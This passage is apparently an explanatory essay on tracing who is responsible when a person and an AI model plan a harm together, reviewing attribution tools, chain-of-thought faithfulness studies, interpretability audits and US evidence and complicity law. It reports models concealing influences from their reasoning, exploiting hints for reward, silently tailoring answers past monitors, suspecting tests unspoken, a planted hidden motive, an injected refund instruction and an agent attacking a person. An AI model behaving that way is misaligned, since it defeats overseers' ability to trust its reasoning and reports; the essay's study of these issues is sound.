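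This is probably because agents often decide things without announcing them, so a low score doesn't mean an agent made few decisions. If someone ran CoTrace on MJ Rathbun's log, it might count the attack on Scott Shambaugh as execution or miss it entirely, since by the operator's account the agent never proposed it to anyone.

Users can also change the score by being vague. In another set of simulations, Kim and colleagues told the users to give only loose hints about what they wanted, and the assistants' share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. A user who wants the harm but would rather not say so will tend to get a low score for shaping it.

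### How reliable the counts are

One of the researchers checked samples of CoTrace's output by hand and accepted 96.6% of the goals, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels. These figures are encouraging, but they cover only what CoTrace extracted, not the requirements it missed. Six of the nine errors in the influence labels credited the wrong party. In some of these, the user had stated a broad goal and the model had worked out the concrete requirement, but CoTrace gave the main credit to the user. If CoTrace made the same mistake with Dana's log, it would name her as the author of Biscuit.

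Kim and colleagues then corrupted the labels on purpose to test how much errors would change their findings. With 30% of the labels wrong, the models' overall share of goal-shaping moved by less than one percentage point. Random errors largely cancel out across the study's 638 conversations, but a court would be looking at one conversation, in which one wrong label could change who appears to have thought of the fraud.

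The result also depends on which language model does the labeling. GPT-5.2, the usual judge, traced 37% of requirements to the assistant. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, found about 2.7 times as many requirements and traced 77% of them to the assistant. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's results were much closer to GPT-5.2's. An expert could therefore avoid the worst disagreements by using strong models and reporting where they differ.

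People's own impressions may not be much better. Ten participants planned trips with a chatbot and rated each side's contribution from 1 to 5, before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis. Their ratings of their own contribution to execution fell by 1.8 points on average. Nine of the ten said they had noticed something new about the collaboration. One said that they agreed with the results but "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the change may have come from participants adjusting their ratings towards the scores they were shown. Either way, a user's sincere memory of who thought of what is weak evidence, especially after they have seen a score.

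Another participant complained that CoTrace had given them no credit for choosing among the chatbot's options. This would be a serious gap in a criminal case, because someone who asks for five ways to raise money and picks the fraudulent one has made the decision, even if they contributed none of the ideas.

### A fraud with scores

Suppose Theo and an AI assistant write an ad together to sell his van, which has 160,000 miles on it. They end up with six requirements for the ad. To keep the arithmetic simple, whoever introduces a requirement gets 1 point, and if a remark by the other party led to it, that party gets half a point.

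| The ad must ... | Introduced by | Prompted by | Theo | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask for $9,000 | Theo | – | 1 | 0 |
| give the mileage as 60,000 | Theo | – | 1 | 0 |
| open with a photo of the interior | Assistant | – | 0 | 1 |
| stay under 120 words | Assistant | – | 0 | 1 |
| offer viewings this weekend | Assistant | Theo, who said he was in a hurry | 0.5 | 1 |
| ask for a $200 deposit | Assistant | Theo, who complained about no-shows | 0.5 | 1 |
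| **Total** | | | **3** | **4** |

The assistant has 4 of the 7 points, or 57%. CoTrace's own scale would give it between 56% and 63%, depending on how strongly Theo's two remarks counted. Yet only the false mileage, which Theo supplied, makes the ad a fraud. Without it, he would have had an honest ad with a deposit and a nice photo. Removing all four of the assistant's suggestions would not have corrected the mileage, and the assistant didn't know the true figure.

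Suppose instead that Theo had asked for the word limit and the assistant had made up the mileage. The score would still be 4 to 3, but the lie would have come from the assistant. The score would also be the same if Theo had simply misread the odometer, which would be a mistake rather than fraud.

Giving the false mileage more weight wouldn't fix this. For Theo to end up with 90% of the points, the false mileage would have to count 34 times as much as any other requirement, and nothing in the conversation determines that number. A person would first have to decide that the mileage was what mattered and that Theo was to blame for it, and then choose a weight to match. Counting contributions doesn't measure guilt, and adding weights only obscures the fact that someone has already judged it.

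The individual rows are more useful than the total because an investigator can find the requirement that makes the plan unlawful, see who introduced it, and then look for evidence of what each party knew about it.

### Removing replies and replaying the conversation

Another approach is to remove part of the conversation and see whether the result changes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using ordinary tasks, such as math problems and database queries, that a simulated user had revealed to a model bit by bit. They replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", fed in the user's original messages again, and compared the final answers.

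What a model has already written clearly affects what it does next. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, replacing all of the model's earlier replies turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. The effect was almost the same in a smaller set of conversations where the researchers padded the replacements to the length of the original replies, so it did not come simply from shortening the conversation.

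Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. About two-thirds of the conversations that improved had more than one such reply, so there was often no single point where things went wrong. When they reran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice more, only 72% came out the same way every time, so an investigator would need many runs before relying on any one effect.

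The method assumes that the user would have typed the same messages whatever the model had said, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a real user might not. Suppose an engineer blanks the reply in which the assistant invented the matching donor. In her next recorded message, Dana still asks whether the donor needs a name, so the assistant will probably invent a donor and name him. The engineer could conclude that the original reply made no difference, even though Dana would never have asked about a name without it. The method is therefore least reliable where indirect influence is strongest. It works better for a single step, such as checking whether the assistant would still have added a surgery date if it had not already invented Biscuit.

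*Offloading Score* (2026), which measures how much people rely on AI for coding, removes the model's part in a different way. A language model replaces each AI-assisted step with the steps a person would have taken alone to make the same code changes. This is a sensible way to estimate how much work the AI saved. Applying it to Dana would mean assuming that she would have invented a sick dog by herself, which is the point in dispute.

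### Finding the decisive step

Engineers face a related problem when a team of AI agents fails at a task and they need to know which agent to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest step that, if the agent had got it right, would have made the task succeed. Three experts spent about 84 hours finding these steps in 184 records of failed tasks, and were unsure about 15–30% of their first answers. Language models did much worse. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the exact step, a different one, was right 14.2% of the time. On the longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, the methods almost never found the exact step.

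Later methods are more accurate. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. On the same 184 records, it identified the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 52.7%. Part of the improvement in finding the step comes from better language models. When Deng and colleagues reran the three 2025 methods with the same newer model, the best of them found the right step 31.5% of the time.

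Accuracy also depends heavily on the test. Some of the highest figures come from the Who&When Pro collection. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's creators took successful runs, planted one error in each, and kept the runs that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program that found 90.9% of these planted errors. When they trained and tested it on natural failures, it found 27.1%.

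| Method | Type of failure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best result for each | Natural | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Natural, same records | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Planted | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | Planted | – | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | Natural, different records | – | 27.1% |

A real joint plan is more like the natural failures, since nobody has planted one error in it for an investigator to find. More importantly, it differs from all of these tests in who can be at fault. In Zhang and colleagues' records, the user sets the task and only the AI agents can be at fault, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well a program could choose between a person and a model. Someone also has to define failure, because a fraudster would count a page that deceives donors as a success.

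Choosing the earliest step can give odd results as well. Suppose Dana noticed that the assistant had made Biscuit up and published the page anyway. The page would have been honest if either the assistant had given a better reply or Dana had deleted Biscuit. The rule picks the assistant's reply because it came first. A court would probably care more about Dana's decision, because she knew Biscuit was made up.

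Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses nearly the opposite rule. His program reruns an agent many times from each step and picks the latest step at which a fresh decision could still have changed the outcome. In his example, a customer-service agent reads a hidden instruction in a message, decides to give a refund, and then issues it. The last step only carries out the decision, so an engineer should look at the step before. In Dana's case, the same rule would pick her decision to publish, although a person's decision can't be rerun this way. Two reasonable rules can therefore blame different parties for the same events.

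Shah also deals with harm that needs two steps together. Suppose a buyer loses money only if Theo gives the false mileage and the assistant puts it in the ad. Taken separately, each step looks fully responsible, because removing either one prevents the loss. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoids counting the harm twice. It adds the steps in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Whichever step comes second completes the harm and gets 1, while the first gets 0. Each step comes second in one of the two orders, so each averages one half.

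In an artificial test, Shah's program gave two equally necessary steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45, and the total was almost exactly right. He has validated the method only on artificial cases. Even if it works just as well on real ones, an even split would describe how the harm depended on the two steps, and it would still be true that only Theo lied.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading a finished record can never separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. They want researchers to return an agent to an exact earlier state, change one thing in the history it sees, and run it again. They also want researchers to measure whether the restored agent behaves like the original.

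Their own test shows why that measurement is needed. They saved 24 states of a simple scripted program whose tools sometimes failed at random, and restored several copies of each. Copies of the same state always behaved the same way, but in 9 of the 24 cases they differed from the original run. When the tools failed more often, this rose to 20 of the 24. The researchers had saved everything except the program's place in its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original.

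In this test, the differences never affected the final grade, and no language model was involved. But an expert witness could show a jury five identical replays of Dana's conversation and be wrong about the original. Replaying a model that runs on a company's servers is harder still because, as Shah notes, it can give different answers even at settings meant to remove randomness.

### What a trace can contribute

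Ye raises an objection that better programs would not remove. He accepts that a trace can be evidence of where an idea came from, but denies that it can determine whether the contribution was legitimate or who must answer for the harm. Those questions depend on what people owe one another in a particular setting. For example, two peer reviewers might use the same criticism from a model. If one has checked it against the paper and can defend it, while the other has pasted it in without understanding it, only the first has made the judgment their own.

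Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review records of how students had used AI for an assignment. Given CoTrace's analysis, the two broadly agreed about what the students had done, but one gave a student a score of 0 and the other left the same student's score at 100. Kim and colleagues describe CoTrace's scores as estimates that do not measure responsibility.

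Ye is right that responsibility needs a rule from outside the trace. He proposes identifying the judgments that a person must be able to explain, endorse and correct. That suits peer review, where the worry is that nobody takes responsibility for the work. It is less suited to crime, because a fraudster has good reason to disown the plan, and disowning it doesn't make him less guilty.

The transcript also records his objection, which is useful in a criminal case. If the record is complete, it can show who first mentioned the harmful detail and what the other party did next. Someone who accepts an invented dog without comment has acted differently from someone who deletes the dog and finds that the assistant has put it back. CoTrace's history of created, revised and deleted requirements could help an investigator find such moments in a conversation of several hundred messages, even without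 the scores.

A trace can also contain evidence of what a person knew, separate from any evidence of who contributed what. Suppose Theo had asked the assistant, an hour before writing the ad, how much a van with 160,000 miles on it was worth. The question adds no requirement to the ad, so it would earn him no points, but he would find it very hard to explain.

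## How far can logs and model reasoning be trusted as evidence of intent?

Theo's question about the value of a van with 160,000 miles on it looks damning only if Theo typed it, and a friend could have borrowed his laptop. Even if Theo did type it, he might have been asking about a different van. If the assistant's recorded reasoning included the sentence "the user wants to hide the mileage", that sentence may have had no effect on what the assistant wrote next.

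Each of these doubts concerns a separate inference: from an account to a person, from the person's words to their purpose, or from a model's output to what caused that output. Good evidence for one inference doesn't support the others. Server records might prove that Theo's laptop sent the question without showing why anyone asked it.

### Who was using the account?

Programs usually connect to a commercial model with an API key, a string of characters that the company uses to identify and bill the customer. Anthropic describes a criminal trade in stolen keys in its September 2026 report. Thieves can resell a key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense. Using a stolen key also hides them, because their activity appears to be the owner's.

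In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software searched for keys that customers had accidentally exposed, then rotated among them so that the attacks blended in with the owners' ordinary traffic. In another case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks against other organizations, including a French retail chain.

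A Russian-speaking criminal broke into an AI vendor's testing system, then switched to the vendor's own keys and kept attacking the vendor along with unrelated targets. Anyone who relied on the billing records would have attributed these attacks to the vendor, including those against its own systems.

When a thief and an owner use the same key, the combined log can look like the work of one person. To tell them apart, investigators need evidence such as where each request came from and whether it fits the owner's usual work. Kenyan lawyers interviewed for Olage's (2026) *What You Tell ChatGPT Be Used as Evidence in Court, Lawyers Warn* say that AI platforms often collect IP addresses and device identifiers as well as account details. These can identify a device but not who was using it. If all the volunteers at Dana's shelter share one login and one office computer, the records may not show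 which of them asked for a sick dog.

A guilty owner can also falsely claim that a thief wrote the messages. That claim would be hard to believe if the messages mentioned things only Dana knew, or if she continued the same conversation from her phone that evening.

### What did the person mean?

Suppose a man's business partner dies of poisoning, and the police find that the man once asked a chatbot which poisons doctors tend to miss. He may have been planning a murder, but he may also have been writing a detective novel, watching a documentary, or worrying that someone was poisoning him. Tech Policy Press' *When Conversations With AI Become Evidence* notes that even apparent admissions in chat logs often serve only as circumstantial evidence, and the man's question isn't an admission.

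If a user says he was writing fiction, investigators can look for the novel. They can also check whether his questions went beyond what a story needs. A novelist may need a plausible poison, but the story doesn't require knowing how it would interact with the medicine his own partner was taking. Curiosity is harder to check because there is no manuscript to look for, though a question typed an hour after a documentary on the subject aired has an obvious explanation. In role-play, "I" may refer to a character, so a prosecutor who quotes one line without the opening of the conversation can make a fictional killer's words look like the user's own.

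People also lie to models about their purpose. The hackers who told Claude they were testing a client's defenses had a criminal reason to lie, but a nurse might claim to be a doctor just to avoid a lecture. Her lie shows that she wanted an answer and expected the truth to make it harder to get, but it is weak evidence of what she would do with the answer.

A true explanation can also mislead. According to Anthropic, one attacker claimed to have received legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Proof that the attacker did real security work would therefore not have shown that a particular break-in was innocent.

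Hindsight makes logs easier to misread. Once investigators know about the poisoning, they will search the man's history for anything related to it and may overlook how many other subjects he asked about. Suppose that 1 in 500 of an innocent person's messages would look sinister after a crime. A history of 20 messages would have about a 4% chance of containing at least one, and a history of 3,000 would have a 99.8% chance. Finding one sinister message in the longer history is almost no evidence of intent, because nearly every innocent person with that many messages would have one too.

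The rate of 1 in 500 is invented, and sinister messages probably come in clusters, but heavy users leave more messages for investigators to misread. Investigators could guard against this by mixing the man's log with logs from similar people who had nothing to do with the death, then giving them all to a reader who doesn't know which is his. A specific plan should still stand out, but an isolated question about poison may not.

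### Does the reasoning show why the model answered as it did?

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Researchers call it faithful if it describes what affected the answer. An unfaithful chain of thought may contain nothing false but leave out a factor that changed the answer.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning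 mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation may still be incomplete.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that their developers have released for anyone to run. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that it was higher because the new hints were more explicit and the judging was more generous, and that the model may also have changed in the meantime.

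The results also depend heavily on the method used to judge the reasoning. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and compared it with a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models.

| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favored this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
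| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

*Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint, from Young.*

The results from the keyword search and Claude Sonnet 4 differed most on the professor. The search accepted any passage that mentioned what the professor believed, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on that belief. Two expert witnesses could disagree in the same way about Dana's log. One might point out that the assistant's reasoning mentions donations, and the other might reply that it never gives them as the reason for inventing Biscuit.

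A log that contains only the model's answers will usually be even less informative. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. But the reasoning can also mislead. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of models' internal activity which found that some models settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning for show.

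Multiple-choice hints are quite unlike the influences on an agent, which may pick up a user's wishes from emails or files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested influences of this kind on 15 models. In one scenario, a model discussed a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees after seeing evidence of the user's politics. The evidence either stated the user's preference outright or implied it through material such as emails, and it appeared in either the user's message or a tool result.

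When an answer followed the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the evidence of the preference came through a tool, even though the wording was identical. The difference was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference.

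The number that matters most to an investigator is how often the preference shapes an answer without the reasoning recording it:

silent tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, silent tailoring occurs in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of cases. Silent tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the evidence came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. Instructing the models to say how each source had shaped their answers narrowed this gap in seven models, but in four of them this was mainly because silent tailoring became more common for evidence in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either.

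Reading the reasoning also gave only limited help. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model that the researchers used as a monitor, scored a tailored transcript higher than an untailored one 71–73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Including the reasoning improved this by only one or two points when the evidence was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the evidence came through a tool. A weaker monitor benefited from the reasoning in both situations but did worse overall.

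These tests concerned political and ethical preferences, so an investigator can't use them to estimate how often reasoning would omit the source of a fraud. They do show that a source's absence from the reasoning is weak evidence that it had no influence. If Dana's assistant had opened last year's appeal in the shared folder, the invented greyhound could have influenced the assistant even if its reasoning never mentioned the file. A mention wouldn't prove influence either, because Gema and colleagues measured whether the reasoning reported a decision and did not test whether that reasoning produced the answer.

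Investigators may not have the original reasoning, because some companies release only a summary. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that summaries can remove hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Suppose the assistant wrote that Dana might want a placeholder or a real case, then chose a dog without deciding which she meant. The summary "the user wants an appeal about a sick dog" would leave out the uncertainty that matters most to her defense.

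Even full access does not guarantee a correct reading. In one of their experiments, a jury of three OpenAI models graded another model's analyses of security flaws, using the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury's verdicts matched a human reviewer's 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time.

### Looking inside the model

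Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity directly, which could reveal influences that don't appear in its reasoning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for describing this activity in English. One copy of a model turns a snapshot of the original's activity, a long list of numbers, into a description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. The two copies are trained together to make the reconstruction closely match the original numbers.

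Anthropic used this method on a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. The descriptions indicated that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, though it never wrote this in its reasoning. They indicated the same suspicion on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of the ordinary conversations examined. The researchers also trained a version of Claude to have a hidden motive and asked an automated auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them.

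The auditor improved but still failed in most attempts, even though the researchers had planted a motive for it to find. In Dana's case, nobody would know whether a motive existed. Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and it looks for recurring themes and other evidence before relying on a description.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to judging descriptions in training by how accurately the internal state can be reconstructed from them. Accurate reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the state, but not that the description is true, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that a summary of the conversation could be enough to distinguish one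 model's internal state from another's. A description that reads "the user wants to mislead donors" might therefore only repeat a suspicion that anyone could form from the transcript.

Researchers get stronger evidence by changing a model's internal state and observing the effect. In one of Anthropic's tests, a description of Claude's internal activity indicated that it planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description and altered the activity to match, and Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This shows that the state affected the verse. Šekrst and Geld point out that such a test doesn't show what kind of state it was, because changing a belief, a representation of the instructions or a mere tendency towards one output could have the same effect.

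An engineer could test the assistant's invention of Biscuit this way. If the assistant no longer invented the dog when some internal state related to deceiving donors was suppressed, that state probably helped to produce him. The state could still be an aim, a recognition of the risk, or just the topic of fundraising fraud. Failing to find such a state would also prove little, because the descriptions Anthropic tested covered only one layer of the model, and the reconstructions captured roughly 60–80% of the variation in its activity. Whatever the engineer found would be evidence about the assistant, not about Dana's intentions.

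### What the record leaves out

All of these methods need a record. Theo could ask one company's model about the van, write the ad with another's, and check the wording on a model that runs on his own computer. The second company would have an ordinary conversation about selling a van, and no company would have a copy of the third conversation. As with MJ Rathbun's operator, who switched between providers, each record might be accurate but give a misleading picture of the whole.

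Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the replies. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, so choosing it is not a sign of guilt. But a court order to the provider may then produce little more than billing records, leaving the customer's own copy, if there is one, as the only evidence of what happened.

People can also be wrong about which company has the record. Anthropic describes resellers who offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model while stealing their login details. A customer who later needed the conversation to prove her innocence would ask Anthropic, which wouldn't have it. An investigator who tested Claude to see how it answered the customer's prompts would be testing the wrong model.

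The Kenyan lawyers in Olage's article warn that a chat deleted from an account may remain on the company's servers. The deletion may itself be evidence. If Dana deleted only the Biscuit conversation, and did so on the night a donor complained, she might have been trying to hide it. But nothing could be inferred about her from the missing chat if the website automatically deleted every chat after a month, and the lost messages might have included the ones in which she asked whether Biscuit was a placeholder.

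The company that has the best record may also be a defendant. In James Gates's lawsuit, OpenAI has an interest in how much ChatGPT appears to have contributed to the alleged plan. A developer may hold the system prompt, the raw reasoning and the results of its safety filters, none of which the user normally sees. It may also be the only party able to rerun the model. Courts can order it to hand over records, but a claimant must know what to ask for, and accurate excerpts can still omit a message that would change their meaning. If the user saved a copy of the conversation, comparing it with the company's can reveal gaps or edits in either.

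### How courts get AI conversations

Lawyers and police can obtain chat logs through subpoenas, search warrants and the exchange of evidence before a civil trial. In the United States, the attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. The prosecution of Bradley Heppner, a financial executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, raised the question of whether either protection covers a conversation with a chatbot.

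FBI agents arrested Bradley Heppner in November 2025, searched his home, and seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. After learning that he was the target of an investigation, Heppner had used Claude to write reports on the arguments he might make in his defense. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the contents with them. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could read the documents (Rakoff 2026, *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*).

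Rakoff gave three reasons for rejecting the attorney-client privilege:

- Claude is not a lawyer, so these were not communications between a client and a lawyer.
- They were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect users' inputs and Claude's outputs and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.
- Heppner did not communicate with Claude to obtain legal advice. Rakoff said this was perhaps a closer question, since Heppner's lawyers said that he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But they had not told him to, so what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any.

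Heppner could not make the reports privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterward. If he typed privileged information from his lawyers into Claude, he also gave up the privilege over that information. The work product doctrine did not protect the reports because his lawyers had neither prepared nor requested them, and the reports did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use Claude, because Claude might then have functioned like a professional assisting the lawyer.

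Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the *Heppner* ruling flawed and argue that it threatens access to legal services through AI tools. They ask what would happen to a defendant who used an AI translator. Their concern is reasonable, particularly for people who can't afford a lawyer to direct every search. According to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the decision leaves open how courts should treat private AI tools and services with different privacy policies. The decision also contrasts with a Michigan civil ruling about a self-represented litigant who used ChatGPT. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* names *Warner v. Gilbarco* as a contrasting case and describes it as protecting work product made with AI.

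The *Heppner* ruling decided whether prosecutors could see the documents, not whether the documents showed fraud. Heppner wrote them after the events in the indictment, so they could only be indirect evidence of his earlier intentions, for instance if he described what he had known at the time. Anyone preparing a defense may also write out the other side's case, and a sentence from it can look like a confession if quoted alone.

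### The user's words and the model's words

A party who wants to use a chat log as evidence must first authenticate it by showing that it is what they claim it is. Daily Journal's *AI-generated evidence in California courts* asks who could do this for AI-generated material, since the person who wrote the prompt and the person who trained the model may both be unable to tell whether a particular output is accurate. Who can authenticate a log depends on what it is meant to prove. An employee who understands the company's logging system might be able to show that the assistant sent Dana a certain reply, but not necessarily that Dana was at the keyboard or that anything in the reply was true.

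Courts also treat the two sides of the conversation differently under the rule against hearsay. University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* reproduces the federal definition, which covers statements made outside the current proceeding that a party offers to prove what they assert. Only a person's assertion counts as a "statement". Dana's message "none of my dogs is ill" fits the definition, but prosecutors could use it against her because the rules make an exception for an opposing party's own statements. Indiana University explains that a party can't use this exception to offer their own statements. If Dana had typed "I'll swap in a real dog later", her lawyer would need another exception to offer it, such as the one for statements of a person's present intentions.

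The assistant's replies are not a person's assertions. Internet Cases (2025) describes a court that rejected a hearsay objection to a machine-generated report, citing an earlier decision about fax transmission logs. A fax log records what a machine did, but a chatbot's reply can look like a witness's account of the world. A comment published by Pace University warns that such output resembles human testimony, although the machine has no memory or intent and nobody can cross-examine it. So a reply may be unreliable even if the hearsay rule doesn't exclude it.

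The assistant's replies are most safely used to show what Dana read. If the assistant warned her in a reply that Biscuit was fictional, the warning is evidence that she knew, whether or not the assistant understood its own words. If she copied a reply into an email to donors, she made the reply's claims herself. But if the assistant's reasoning included the sentence "the user intends to deceive donors", a prosecutor who offered it as proof of her intent would be treating a model's guess as an expert's opinion.

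A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, would address part of this problem. It would apply to AI output that amounts to an expert opinion (Bloomberg Law, *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, 2026). The law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes it as extending to machines the test judges already use to decide whether an expert's methods are reliable. Critics, including the American Association for Justice, objected that it was too broad. In its May 2026 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) declined to recommend action and said it had revised the proposal. Bloomberg Law estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

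## When does criminal law treat a helper as an accomplice?

Suppose prosecutors show a jury Dana's log and prove that she knew Biscuit did not exist. She has committed fraud, with help from the assistant that wrote the page, the volunteer who posted it, and the hosting company that kept it online. Under the law of complicity, a helper shares her guilt only if prosecutors show that someone committed the crime, that the helper assisted or encouraged it, and that the helper had the required mental state.

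The help can be small. In the Supreme Court's *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), Justice Kagan explained that a helper need only assist with one part of a crime. She cited an earlier case in which the Court upheld a man's conviction for aiding mail fraud although he had mailed nothing. Posting Dana's page would therefore be enough help, even if the volunteer wrote none of it. Federal law treats an accomplice as a principal, so the volunteer could face the same range of sentences as Dana.

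Because so little help is enough, a rule based on help alone would make many innocent people accomplices. The electricity company and whoever sold Dana the laptop also helped her, but their mental state was different from the volunteer's.

There must also be a crime to assist. If Dana honestly believed Biscuit was a placeholder, she committed no fraud and nobody can be her accomplice. A volunteer who knew the truth and posted the page anyway might then be guilty as the principal.

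### Purpose or knowledge?

American courts have argued for almost a century about whether a helper must want the crime to succeed or only know about it. Judge Learned Hand gave the classic statement of the first view in *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Peoni sold counterfeit bills to Regno, who sold them to Dorsey. A jury convicted Peoni as an accomplice to Dorsey's possession of the bills, but Hand's court reversed. It held that an accomplice must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about", and once Regno had paid for the bills, Peoni had no interest in what he did with them. According to a brief from NACDL, the national association of criminal defense lawyers, every federal appeals court has since adopted Hand's test.

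In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California court applied similar reasoning to a business. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, recounts that Lauria gave them no special treatment and tolerated them as long as they paid their bills. The court held that his knowledge did not make him part of a conspiracy. A jury could have inferred purpose if he had charged them inflated prices, offered a service with no lawful use, or done far more business with them than lawful demand could explain. The offense was minor, and the court left open whether knowledge alone might be enough for a serious felony.

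Section 2.06 of the *Model Penal Code* follows Hand's view and requires an accomplice to have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offense. An early draft would also have covered people who knowingly gave substantial help, but the American Law Institute rejected that provision. The code relaxes the purpose requirement for the results of the conduct. If a passenger urges a driver to race through a town and the car kills someone, the passenger must have wanted the driver to race, but need only have been reckless about the death to be an accomplice to manslaughter.

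*Rosemond* narrowed the gap between purpose and knowledge. Rosemond and two others went to a park to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer punched one of them and ran off with the drugs, and one of the sellers fired a gun. Witnesses disagreed about who fired, so prosecutors argued that Rosemond was guilty of an armed drug deal even if someone else had. The Supreme Court held that a person who actively takes part in a crime, knowing its full extent in advance, intends all of it, whether he joins in "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding".

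This largely settles the case of the volunteer who knows there is no dog, gains nothing and feels sorry for the donors. She is an active participant who chose to go ahead, so her regret would not protect her from liability in federal court. The hosting company's case is less clear. In a footnote to *Rosemond*, the Court declined to decide whether a gun-store owner is an accomplice if he sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the gun will be used. *Rosemond* therefore treats knowledge as enough for active participants, but leaves indifferent suppliers to *Peoni* and *Lauria*.

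The helper must also gain this knowledge early enough to act on it. If Rosemond first saw the gun when walking away would have been more dangerous than finishing the sale, a jury could find that he intended only an unarmed deal. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that this confuses intent with motive. A man who steals bread to feed his family still intends to steal it, and the law deals with his reasons through defenses such as necessity, which the defendant usually has to prove. Alito's distinction is sound, but the majority's rule has a practical advantage when a group's plan changes halfway through, because the jury must consider what each person could still have done after learning of the change.

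### England and the international courts

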